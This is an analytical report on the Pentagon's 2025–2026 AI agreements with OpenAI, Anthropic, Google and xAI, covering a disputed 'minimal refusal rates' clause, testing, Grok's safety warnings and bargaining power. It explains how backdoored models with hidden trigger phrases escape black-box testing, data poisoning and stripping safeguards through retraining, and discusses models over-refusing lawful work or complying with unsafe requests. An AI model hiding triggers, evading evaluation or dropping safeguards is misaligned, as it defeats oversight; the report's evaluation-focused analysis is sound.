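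OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" He said the document seemed to be an early draft from the department, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the department had agreed to remove it. Department spokesperson Jacob Bliss gave a narrower denial, saying the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

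OpenAI signed a further amendment on 27 February, three weeks after the signature form. If P00003 had contained the phrase and the new amendment had replaced it, Bliss's statement would still be true because of the word "active", but OpenAI's would be false. The two denials therefore do not fully support each other. The February amendment has the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government has redacted all the text beneath it.

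There is decent evidence that the document was final. The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts and had told the department to leave out drafts, none of the released documents is marked as a draft, and the government's lawyer at first confirmed this one. But both parties now say that it was a draft, and a clerical mistake is plausible in a release of more than 400 pages. The signature form is separate from the disputed text, and negotiators often keep the same number on a document while they revise it, so the parties could have signed a P00003 with different wording.

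Procurement records do not settle the question either. The HigherGov record shows that the parties amended OpenAI's agreement but does not indicate the wording on refusals. The executed P00003 would resolve the question, and either the department or OpenAI could have released it when The Intercept asked.

The department's aims are less disputed. OpenAI says the department proposed the language, and the department has not denied asking for it. The episode is therefore fairly good evidence of what the department wanted, though poor evidence of OpenAI's obligations.

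It is unclear what the language would have meant in practice. Khlaaf told The Intercept that minimal refusal was "likely referring to little or no safeguards". A more charitable reading is that the department wanted to stop models from refusing legitimate military work. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to rank enemy fighters as targets for drone strikes. That is sensible when the user is a member of the public, but a military planner may have the legal authority to do the task, and a model that stops helping halfway through urgent, lawful work is also unreliable.

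A well-written clause could have distinguished requests that a model should carry out from those it should decline, for example because they are unlawful. Evaluators might test 500 of each. A model that refused 2 percent of the first group and 95 percent of the second would be helpful and reasonably careful. A model that refused nothing would fail every request in the second group, yet it would qualify more easily under the published definition, which is based only on how often a model refuses.

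The same passage also comes closest to a safety condition in the published text, because it made testing part of what OpenAI had to deliver. It would meet the basic definition of one if the department could withhold payment until OpenAI had done the testing. Even then, the condition would be weak because the quoted wording sets no pass mark. OpenAI could have run the tests, found serious problems, made some improvements and completed the task. The February amendment has an identical heading, which suggests that the testing work survived, whether or not the language on refusals did.

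### The February 2026 amendment

The 27 February amendment allowed the department to use OpenAI's models on classified networks. According to The Intercept, it also provided for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, helping government employees install and use the system. The company could send these engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations.

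These engineers could improve safety by noticing faults early and explaining the model's limits to the people who rely on it, and they could supply expertise the department lacks. But they would continue the reliance on vendors that the Defense Innovation Unit noted in 2022. Their stated job is to help people use the product, and the published text does not require them to test it or report failures.

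The government has redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section in full, and the heading alone does not show what the parties agreed to. The section might give the department control over updates, require a person to supervise certain uses, or let OpenAI check whether the department is respecting its restrictions. It would be a safety condition if it required OpenAI to keep the system's error rate below a certain level, but closer to a usage restriction if it let OpenAI monitor the department.

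The Intercept notes that the released documents on xAI's and Google's equivalent agreements contain no such section. This doesn't show that those companies accepted less oversight, because when The Intercept published its articles, the government had not yet released the other companies' agreements for classified networks, which are the most likely to have a similar section. Anthropic refused to sign an agreement of this kind.

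OpenAI's amendment, dated 27 February, does not contain the full terms that applied from March onward. The company and the department added further language on domestic surveillance within days, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

### How much the missing text could change

Later versions of the agreements added new deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Either reason could apply to a testing requirement, so officials would probably redact a serious safety condition. For example, if a clause required a model to detect 95 percent of a certain kind of cyberattack, an adversary who read it would learn that up to 5 percent might get through. Competitors might also learn how well the vendor's product performs.

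The released papers also do not cover some agreements at all. The department announced on 1 May 2026 that it had reached deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), sent in July, Sen. Warren complained that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". These deals could contain stricter or looser terms than the 2025 agreements.

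Some evidence suggests that the 2025 agreements contain no strong safety, testing or reliability condition. When DefenseScoop asked the CDAO that year how it had vetted the models before making the awards, an official described in general terms what the awards were for. If the office had secured a testing requirement, it could have said so without disclosing the pass mark. This is only weak evidence, because officials sometimes give vague answers for no good reason.

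The department agreed to pay fixed amounts for specific work, so the contract documents probably contain rules for deciding when a company has finished a task. Judging from the visible tasks, these rules seem to mostly concern whether the company delivered a briefing, an exercise or a working prototype, rather than how often its model makes mistakes. The success criteria and the full list of deliverables would be the best places to check this.

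## Who tested the models, and did the results affect what was bought?

Soon after the July 2025 awards, a reporter asked the CDAO what it had done to establish that the four companies' models could be trusted for military work. A defense official replied by email that the department "will assess both the opportunities and risks of frontier AI models" as part of the prototyping and was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". The official declined to answer follow-up questions, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

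The statement puts the assessment after the award and mentions no earlier tests, though it does not rule them out. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to the reporter. Anthropic said it did "rigorous safety testing" but did not describe any tests with or for the department.

### Testing before or after the award

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the department's AI office before the CDAO. He told DefenseScoop the reply was a missed opportunity. He thought the CDAO should simply have said it would work with the companies to understand their test and evaluation, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. He said he had always talked publicly about testing when he ran the center, without giving away anything sensitive.

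Shanahan did not object to experimenting with the models. "Play around with it," he said. But he thought operational use required confidence in them, based on both the companies' test results and the government's own tests.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute wanted more testing, and wanted it done earlier. She said that proper test and evaluation usually takes much longer than the department had spent on these awards, and that published results suggested the models would fall short of the usual thresholds for critical military systems. She accepted that some experimental contracts might not need such checks, but thought these did because the CDAO had announced them as a way to address "critical national security challenges".

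Khlaaf also argued that experiments carry their own risks. If the department fine-tunes a model on sensitive data, outsiders might be able to extract some of it by studying the model's answers. An attacker might also have planted a hidden behavior in the model by tampering with its training data.

The department can reasonably argue that a prototype exists to find out whether a system works. In mid-2025 it had not settled what it would use the models for, and evaluators can't measure a model's reliability at an undefined task. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a model put through a long test before the award might no longer have been on sale when the test ended.

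This defense holds for a contained trial. Suppose 20 logistics planners try a model on invented supply data and check every answer by hand. There is no sensitive data to leak, and nobody acts on a wrong answer. Testing the model during the trial is then cheaper than testing it beforehand, and probably more informative.

The defense fails once people rely on the models' answers for real work, which happened fairly quickly. The department launched GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI portal, with Google's Gemini in December 2025, five months after Google's award. More than 1.7 million personnel had used the portal by the end of August 2026, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*. The department recommends its version of ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and Grok for tasks such as acquisition research and supply-chain management.

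These are mostly office tasks, but Khlaaf warned that small errors in administrative work can build up and affect more serious decisions. For example, a model might misstate the stock of a spare part in a summary, and a planner might then schedule aircraft that cannot fly. She gave no estimate of how often this happens. A buyer could find out by testing, since these errors are easy to spot when someone has the correct figure.

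The case for testing before classified use is even stronger. *The Intercept* reports that the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools on the department's classified networks. Anthropic's model, Claude, had already been used in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. *The Intercept* also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".

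The military used Claude in the Maduro operation through Anthropic's partnership with the software company Palantir, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). This use is therefore poor evidence of how the CDAO managed its own prototypes, but it does show that by early 2026 the military was using frontier AI for much more than experiments.

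Vendors may also learn little about how their models perform in such settings. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a role in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. According to The Intercept, he did not know. If vendors can't see their models' failures, the department has to find them itself.

### What a buyer can test without the weights

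A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to a prompt. Shanahan said it would be "a big deal" if the companies had shared them, because the government could then do much more than it can with ordinary access. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop, "we do not share our model weights."

Evaluators with ordinary access can send prompts to a model and score the replies, which is enough to answer many of the questions a military buyer would care about. They can count how often a summary omits an important fact, check whether the model gives the same answer when asked twice, or hide a malicious instruction in a document to see whether the model follows it. The department did not need any company's model weights to run tests like these in 2025.

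Ordinary access has serious limits, though. Evaluators test the whole service, including any filters and standing instructions the vendor has added, and the vendor can change these after the test. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, evaluators have to send their test questions there, which is a problem when the questions are classified.

Rare, deliberately hidden faults are harder to find. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to give false coordinates whenever a prompt contains a certain three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such phrases, so evaluators who sent a million ordinary prompts would almost certainly never see the fault.

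If evaluators had the weights, they could keep a fixed copy of the model on government computers and be sure that the version they tested was the version in use. They could retrain it to stop refusing requests, which would reveal abilities that its safeguards conceal. They could also examine its internal activity for signs of hidden triggers, although no known method reliably finds them all.

A buyer can get some of these benefits without the weights. A contract could require the vendor to freeze a version for testing and give notice of any update. The vendor could also supply a copy with its safeguards removed. Developers frequently do this for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic's refusal to share its weights therefore ruled out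 some tests, but the department could still ask for a good deal of access.

Anthropic's official instead cited an international certification for responsible AI and Claude's scores on public leaderboards for resisting manipulation and avoiding hallucination. The certification covers how a company manages AI and is little evidence of a given model's accuracy. For hallucination, the official cited the MASK leaderboard, which measures whether a model lies under pressure. An honest model can still get its facts wrong. The leaderboards are useful for comparing products, but none of this evidence covered a military task.

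### What the government knew about Grok

xAI's award is the hardest to defend. About a week before the award, the company released an update that led Grok to make racist comments and call itself "MechaHitler" (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). The department told Mathews that it was "excited to work" with xAI and the other companies.

Khlaaf attributed the outburst to a change xAI had made to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's own. If she is right, this helps the department's case in one respect, because xAI could easily reverse the change and the government could run Grok with different instructions. But it also means a vendor can change a model's behavior overnight without retraining it. A test in June would not have caught the problem, so the department would have needed the right to test again after each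 update.

The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that several parts of the government had concerns about Grok. The table lists these concerns and what followed from them.

| Office | Reported finding | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDAO, during the Biden administration | Sources of training data hard to track, weak guardrails, too little red teaming by xAI | The CDAO declined to pursue any use of Grok |
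| National Security Agency (NSA), November 2024 | Security concerns that other models, including Claude, did not raise | Some parts of the department avoided Grok |
| The department's responsible-AI team, before mid-February 2026 | Safety problems and doubts about whether Grok met government ethics and standards | The team's memos went up the chain of command, and the department went ahead |
| General Services Administration (GSA), by February 2026 | A tendency to comply with unsafe requests when run without added guardrails | Grok stayed off USAi, a site where federal employees try out models |

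The findings seem to have affected what the department bought, at least until 2025. That year, the CDAO gave xAI an award the same size as the others, and in February 2026 the department reached a deal with the company to use Grok in classified systems.

Almost all of this evidence comes from one *Journal* article, which relied heavily on unnamed people familiar with the reviews. Futurism and Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* repeated the main points, but both drew on the *Journal*. The GSA findings have the best support because the *Journal* quotes the agency's report directly. A GSA official, Gruenbaum, also confirmed on the record that the agency had evaluated xAI's models, though he did not say what it found.

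The findings also may not apply to the product the department uses. xAI released two new generations of Grok between the NSA's review and the July 2025 award. The GSA's warning was about "unguarded configurations", and the department could have added guardrails. Some officials also saw a use for Grok's weaknesses. They found it effective at imitating an adversary, which helps in war games.

People who had reviewed Grok for the government told the *Journal* that recent testing still showed it to be more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell did not address the findings in his reply. He said the department looked forward to deploying Grok on GenAI.mil "in the very near future".

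Matthew Johnson, the department's chief of responsible AI, had resigned about two weeks earlier. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because he thought safety and governance had become an afterthought. His public post about leaving praised his team, which he said had been "continually faced with impossible situations". The part the *Journal* quoted did not mention Grok.

Members of Congress repeatedly asked what the department had done about these concerns. In September 2025, Senator Warren's office (2025) published her request to know who would be accountable for any failures caused by Grok. Six senators asked in a letter of 9 February 2026 whether officials had reviewed the earlier incidents or compared Grok with other systems (U.S. Senate, 2026). On 15 March, Warren (2026) asked whether the department had done any test and evaluation of Grok at all, and whether it had required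 fixes for the problems that the NSA and GSA had raised.

No answer to these questions appears to be public as of early December 2026, though the department may have answered privately. When a reporter asked about the September letter, a spokesperson said the department "responds directly to the author", according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*. Any private answers did not satisfy Warren (2026), who complained in July that the department had not yet given Congress meaningful details of its testing and safeguards. She asked again how it compared the accuracy of different companies' models.

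Testing may have delayed Grok. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that it would go live inside the department later that month, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). Axios described it as available on unclassified systems in February, but the department did not add it to GenAI.mil until 31 August, after the classified deal. Officials might have spent those months testing Grok's answers, waiting for a security approval or settling the terms.

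The public evidence therefore supports a fairly narrow criticism. If the *Journal*'s account is right, officials had serious warnings about Grok before they cleared it for classified use. It is unknown whether they retested it and found the problems fixed. If they did, the obvious answer to Warren's question would have been to say so.

### The cuts to the weapons-testing office

On 27 May 2025, 20 days before the OpenAI award, Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of weapon systems. Its staff was to fall from 94 people to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor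 support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that the office performed redundant functions not required by law, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

A U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 12 August, from members of both armed services committees, gives a steeper fall, from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30. The figures probably differ because the letter counts authorized posts, some of which may have been vacant, and leaves out military staff. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173.

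Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might make the office's second opinions worse but might not affect safety, since the military services would still run their own tests. But the office's remaining staff told GAO auditors that they had taken on more programs, some in areas they did not know well, and that they thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026).

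Khlaaf said cutting the office "speaks for itself" as a sign of the department's attitude to testing. The cuts are reasonable evidence of the department's priorities, but they probably made no difference to the four AI agreements. Nothing public suggests the office had a role in the agreements. It concentrates on large weapons programs, and in February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 weapons programs in the "middle tier", a quicker route for prototypes and fielding. Even at full strength, the office would probably have left software prototypes like these to the CDAO.

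The cuts could matter more if the department later builds one of these models into a weapon on the office's list. Evaluators would then have to test the model and the weapon together, with fewer specialists to check the work.

Staffing at the department's responsible-AI office, which dates from 2022, bears more directly on the agreements. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO findings that the office had filled only 3 of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026. That same month, Johnson, who appears to have led the office, left, and the department moved Grok and ChatGPT toward classified networks. A staff of three could write a good memo about a model's risks but could not test several models across all of the department's uses.

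### Audits and evaluations since the awards

Neither of the Pentagon's main government auditors appears to have published an audit of the four agreements or the models on GenAI.mil.

The closest study is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which examined 13 AI purchases in depth, four of them by the department, and analyzed 44 contracts and agreements. The most recent of these dated from February 2025, four months before the OpenAI award. The report also covered, in less detail, some well-publicized purchases announced in fiscal year 2025.

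They found that the department was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, including which contract terms on testing had worked, because its policies did not require it to. Without those lessons, an official negotiating with an AI company for the first time would have to work out what to ask for, while the company could draw on its experience of earlier negotiations. The department agreed to start collecting the lessons.

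The department's inspector general has done less on the subject. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) came out seven months before the first award. In June 2026 the inspector general opened a follow-up, announced in the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), to check whether officials have acted on the recommendations of five earlier reports. One is the 2024 evaluation, and two are about quantum technologies. Judging by their titles, none of the five covers the 2025 agreements or GenAI.mil, although the inspector general may still widen the follow-up.

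The lack of an audit is not very surprising, because GAO took 18 months to complete its report on AI purchases. At that pace, if it had started auditing the four agreements on the day of the July awards, it would finish in January 2027.

The department could publish results much sooner, since it runs the portal. It has published figures on use, but no evaluation of Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok as they work on GenAI.mil. In May 2026 it announced that 1.3 million people had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. Warren criticized the department for offering no other evidence of success. The figures show that staff want the tools, but they don't measure how accurate the answers are. The CDAO, the obvious office to publish better evidence, became the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*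 (2026).

CAISI is the most likely source of independent test results. On 5 May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier partnerships with other developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across the government can take part through a taskforce on AI and national security. The CDAO and the NSA were among the taskforce's first members in 2024, so the department very likely sees at least some of the results.

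These evaluations came too late to inform some of the decisions. CAISI announced its agreement with xAI ten months after the company's Pentagon award and more than two months after the deal to use Grok in classified systems. The evaluations also focus on national security capabilities and risks, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, rather than the department's everyday uses.

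No public document shows that a CAISI result led the department to change, delay or cancel a purchase. NIST describes the resulting product changes as "voluntary", so a developer that learns of a flaw can choose whether to fix it. The department would need a term in its own contract to require a fix.

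## How much bargaining power did the contracts give the department?

The department's ability to obtain such a term depended on how much each side needed the deal. Bargaining power comes largely from outside options, meaning what each side would have if the talks failed. Either side can turn down a difficult counterpart if it has plenty of alternatives, which are other customers for a company and other suppliers for a buyer.

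If an agreement would earn a company $10 million more than the next-best use of its engineers' time, the company should accept a safety test that costs it $3 million rather than lose the deal, but it should refuse one that costs $12 million unless the department pays part of the bill. The department makes a similar calculation, and it can insist on the test if it would lose little by going without this company's model.

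The department's bargaining power depends mainly on the contract's share of the company's revenue, the value to the company of any later work, the number of rival sellers, and the department's cost of switching to one of them.

### What the money was worth to the companies

OpenAI said in June 2025 that its annualized revenue had reached $10 billion, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025). Annualized revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year. Breaking Defense reported that the department first expected OpenAI to finish the work by July 2026, about a year after the award. If the department had spent the full $200 million ceiling by then, OpenAI would have received 2 percent of its annualized revenue. The agreement now runs for two years, so the ceiling averages $100 million a year, or 1 percent. The department committed about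 $2 million at signing, or 0.02 percent.

Anthropic's later revenue figures show how quickly these shares can shrink. Particle News puts its annualized revenue at roughly $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion by June. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, or about $67 billion annualized.

| Company and period | Annualized revenue | $100 million a year as a share | $2 million as a share |
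| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | $10 billion | 1% | 0.02% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $14 billion | 0.7% | 0.014% |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | $47 billion | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $67 billion | 0.15% | 0.003% |

In the third quarter, Anthropic took in about $183 million a day. At that rate, its revenue would match the contract's two-year ceiling in about 26 hours and the money committed at signing in 16 minutes. Google's contract is an even smaller share of revenue, since its parent company takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

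These small percentages are a poor guide to whether a company would accept a particular condition. Even a very large company has a reason to take a profitable $200 million contract, unless the condition would cost it more than the contract is worth.

Suppose a company keeps 20 percent of what the department pays as profit. The full ceiling would earn it $40 million, leaving $37 million after $3 million of testing. The $2 million committed at signing would earn it only $400,000. To justify the testing, the company would need about a 7 percent chance of receiving the full ceiling instead of just the first payment. The department could have improved those odds cheaply, for example by promising $5 million to each company whose model passed.

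Some conditions, such as sharing model weights, would cost a company far more than testing. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it was raising money at a $300 billion valuation. If sharing its weights created a one-in-a-thousand chance of a theft that halved the company's value, the expected loss would be $150 million, several times the likely profit on the contract. The department was therefore probably offering enough money to secure tests of particular uses, but not access to the weights.

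### What the ceiling leaves out

The ceiling may understate what a company stood to gain, because a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without new bids. The department's larger AI programs suggest how much a production contract could be worth. The department plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 on the Maven Smart System, software that helps commanders analyze intelligence and choose targets, according to Toh and Ayoub. In 2025 the Army gave Palantir, which built Maven, a contract worth up to $10 billion for data and AI tools.

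Follow-on work worth $1 billion a year to a developer would have equaled 10 percent of OpenAI's revenue in mid-2025, and a company would accept a good deal of testing for that. But large follow-on contracts go mostly to firms that build software around a model or host the data, and the developer gets only part of the money. The contract values are also only upper limits. In 2018 the Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. The work produced no effective prototype, and the Army later reassigned the contract to another company.

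Access to classified work is valuable to a company beyond what the contract pays. Approval for a classified network takes a long time, so the first company to get it has little competition for a while. Its staff also learn what military users need, which should help it win the next contract.

An award can also help a company sell to the rest of the government. OpenAI launched a sales initiative with its award, called OpenAI for Government, which also included its existing work for customers such as NASA, the Treasury and the National Institutes of Health. Breaking Defense interpreted this as a sign that the company expected more contracts.

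The value of the federal market varies by company. Government contracts account for less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the prospectus for its planned stock listing, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). That figure may understate the market's potential, because President Trump had told agencies months earlier to stop using Anthropic's products. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, described its relationships with US agencies as critical to its business in its own filing. The department probably has more leverage over xAI than the AI contract alone would give it, since a serious dispute could put SpaceX's other government work at risk.

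Reputation may matter even more than government sales. The department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, and Hegseth ordered it to bar its contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with the company (Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026)). Anthropic replied that Hegseth lacked the authority to do this, according to Capital Brief. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that some contractors were cutting ties within a week.

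Anthropic warned investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" as a result of government actions (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Customers might also delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protections in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

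Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so these warnings are weak evidence of actual losses. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled between February and June, while the dispute was at its height. Growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to problems with Anthropic's models and stronger competition. The dispute did not cripple the business, though it may have cost the company sales that rapid growth concealed.

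The threat to Anthropic's other customers also did not come from the 2025 agreement. Any large customer can decline to renew a contract, but only a government can try to stop other companies from dealing with a supplier, and the department's power as a buyer was modest by comparison. The Commerce Department also used government power in June 2026, when it put export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, according to the company's prospectus. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers until the restrictions were lifted.

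### How much the department depended on Claude

The department also had something to lose. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the department's requirements for classified use, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. In February 2026, Claude was still the only frontier model on the department's classified systems, where it ran through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. A senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*.

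The lack of an alternative would have weakened any safety condition on classified work. If Claude had failed a reliability test that February, the department could have refused to use it, but had no other frontier model to use instead. Officials in that position have a strong incentive to excuse a failure or lower the pass mark, and the vendor knows they do.

The military's behavior after the ban is further evidence of dependence. CBS News reported that the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran (Ticong (2026), *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). Washington Post sources cited by Capital Brief said Claude was still running inside Maven at the time.

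The migration away from Claude gives a rare measurement of switching costs.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 27 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider |
| Early March | News outlets report that the military is still using Claude in the Iran war |
| 8 June | Tech Times reports that the department is testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
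| 27 August | The six months end |
| 10 September | A senior official says that about 90 percent of the work has moved |
| 30 September | The official's target for moving the rest |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the department has stopped using Anthropic's tools |

The June entry comes from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the September figure and added that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carries the BBC's report.

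The department therefore missed its six-month deadline but seems to have finished by early October, after about seven months. Michael did not explain what the 90 percent measured. He had led the department's talks with Anthropic, so he had a reason to present the move as a success. The BBC's report makes it more likely that he was right about the timing.

A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to remove one model and install another. The slow work was disconnecting Claude from each tool that used it and getting the security approval that every replacement needed before it could run on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office in the department "takes months and months and months".

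Adding a vendor to an unclassified system can also be slow. The department approved ChatGPT for unclassified work only after months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

Users had to adjust as well. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers to check. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. An analyst might know, for example, that Claude tended to garble dates in long reports, and so miss it when a replacement confused two similar place names. A buyer could reduce this safety risk by testing both models on the same documents and telling users where their errors differ.

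Michael said, without giving figures, that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. That official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the remark is not a fair comparison of the models either. Neither the full cost of the migration nor the total amount of work lost to it is public.

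Seven months is a serious delay in wartime, but short compared with the time it takes to replace an aircraft or a warship. Switching may have been fairly easy because, by Kahn's account, the department was using Claude more like a chatbot on top of existing software. If the department comes to rely on agents that carry out long tasks across many systems, it will have more to rebuild the next time it switches, and the vendor will have more bargaining power.

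Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. His main concern was performance, since the leading model changes often. But having several approved models also lets the department threaten more credibly to withdraw one that fails a test. In October 2026, the department was therefore in a much stronger position to demand a safety condition on classified work than it had been in February.

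### Did four awards strengthen the buyer?

The parallel awards probably made it easier for the department to leave Anthropic. When the relationship broke down, the department already had agreements with three of Anthropic's rivals, and it could extend OpenAI's work to classified networks with an amendment. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. Starting a new purchase would presumably have taken longer.

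Competition among suppliers should also help a buyer that wants safer products. If the department required all four companies to pass the same test, any company that refused could lose the work to one that agreed. Companies might also compete for the best score. A company could gain an advantage over the others by offering less testing only if the department was willing to accept less.

In 2026 the companies undercut each other on usage restrictions. The department wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which would let it use a model for any legal purpose. A senior administration official told Axios that one company had already accepted this at every level of classification, and another source identified the company as xAI. The official was confident that OpenAI and Google would follow, though people familiar with those talks were less sure. One of Axios' sources admitted that the dispute had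 been a useful way to show the other three companies what to expect in their own talks.

The events of 2026 show that rivalry among vendors helped the department resist usage restrictions it disliked, because a vendor can win favor by dropping a term that limits its customer. They don't show that rivalry would have defeated a safety condition the department wanted, since that kind of term limits the vendor and only the customer can drop it.

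Rivalry could still harm safety if officials care more about speed. If one company wants three months to test a new model for intelligence work and another offers to deliver immediately, the department can take the faster offer, whereas with a single supplier it would have to wait. Careful companies would soon learn that testing loses them business. The 2025 awards did nothing to discourage this, since xAI received the same contract ceiling as its rivals despite the government's reported warnings about Grok.

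The department also seems to have obtained product changes through small contracts. By February 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their models' ordinary safeguards for unclassified military use as part of their agreements. Adjusting safeguards for one customer may be cheap, so this does not prove that the companies would have accepted expensive demands. But it undermines the argument that a contract worth 2 percent of revenue or less gave the department no influence over what it received.

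The number of rivals depends on the task. Several companies can supply a model that drafts slides or summarizes regulations, but far fewer wanted to work on weapons. When the department held a $100 million contest in January 2026 for software to direct drone swarms, xAI was the only frontier developer to bid, though OpenAI had a limited role translating voice commands into digital instructions. A buyer has little leverage over its only willing supplier, and reliability matters a great deal for drone swarms.

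### Why companies accept or avoid defense work

A company's outside options include staying out of the defense market. Bowne analyzes this choice using social exchange theory, which holds that people and organizations stay in a relationship when its rewards compare well with their alternatives. Bowne's "optimal buyer theory" applies this idea to government contracts. On this view, the department can become more attractive to companies by changing how it buys, even if it doesn't pay more.

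Bowne found that the AI firms in the study preferred contracts that let them develop a product in stages over contracts with fixed requirements. A safety condition written as a 200-page specification that takes a year to amend would therefore put many firms off. They would probably object less to a short test that they and the department design together and repeat with each new version. Such a test would also suit a product that changes every few months. It would still need a firm pass mark to count as a condition.

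Employees and the public can also make it harder for a company to do defense work. Google abandoned its part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, after its engineers revolted in 2018. Scientific American reports that OpenAI added limits on domestic surveillance to its 2026 deal after a backlash inside and outside the company. Such pressure gives a company more bargaining power when it seeks usage restrictions, because its negotiators can truthfully say that staff might leave. It should weaken the company's position against a safety condition, since few engineers would protest a requirement that their model work properly.

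The department's treatment of Anthropic could make other firms warier of defense work. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September 2026 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The next month, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials urged the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). If companies come to believe they could lose their commercial customers over a contract dispute, some may charge more for defense work or avoid it, leaving the department with fewer competing suppliers.

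There was little sign of this by May 2026, when the department announced its deals with eight companies. But those companies signed before the appeals court ruled, when they could still hope that judges would limit the department's power.

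## What did the department use its bargaining power to demand?

The department used its bargaining power mainly to remove vendors' limits on how it could use their models. When Anthropic insisted on keeping two of those limits, the government ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and tried to stop defense contractors from doing any business with the company. No public record shows the department pressing a vendor nearly as hard to pass a test or keep its error rate down.

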